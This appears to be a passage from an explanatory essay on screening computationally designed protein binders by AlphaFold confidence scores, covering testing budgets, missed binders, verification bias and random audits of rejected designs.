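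If the budget doesn't cover every design above 5%, the laboratory should first test the designs most likely to work. Compared with discarding a design that has a chance w of working, testing it gains 20w − 1 times the cost of a test. The gain is 9 times that cost at a 50% chance and equal to it at 10%. If a predictor ever became reliable enough, the laboratory could use the best designs without testing them, and would go back to testing doubtful ones. For identifying molecules from mass spectra, where an answer is useful without further experiments, *When should we trust the annotation?* already suggests sending the doubtful cases to an expert.

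### What the laboratory never sees

Testing only the top designs misses many that work. In the 41 rankings, a laboratory that tested only the top ten designs in each would have found about 160 of the 350 binders (46%) with a third of the tests, and missed about 190.

A stricter threshold can yield almost no false positives while discarding many good candidates. *Multiobjective VHH discovery through integrated high-throughput screening and AlphaFold3-guided structural prioritization* reports on small antibody fragments that bind snake toxins. In one set of 178 fragments, 36 had an ipTM above 0.8, and 35 of those were real binders, but many other fragments that bound in experiments scored below 0.8. In another set, only 1 of 22 predictions made with the same threshold was right for fragments that bind only one particular toxin.

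Some discarded designs work in a way the designer didn't intend. In *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion*, one antibody fragment attached to the intended part of a coronavirus protein, but at a different angle than intended. AlphaFold 3, released after the design work, predicted the real arrangement, so a filter that compares its prediction with the intended structure would have rejected the fragment. Rejecting it would be correct if the angle matters, but would otherwise discard a useful binder.

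Testing only high-scoring designs leads to verification bias, as labelling only flagged sentences did, so the laboratory can't tell whether its filter works. Suppose it makes 1,000 designs and tests the 100 with the highest scores, and 40 bind. If 60 of the other 900 would also have bound, the filter is very useful. If 360 would have, the filter is worthless, because the success rate is 40% in both groups. Testing 30 of the rejected designs at random would probably show which case is true, since about 2 would bind in the first and 12 in the second. Like the tourist office's random audits, these tests spend money that could have gone to more promising candidates.

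The initial evidence for the AlphaFold filter came from tests that included designs it would have rejected. Before running their own campaigns, Bennett and colleagues compared the predictors' scores with test results for about a million designs from an earlier project that had not used such a filter. Enough of the poorly scored designs had failed to show that pAE interaction could separate binders from the rest.
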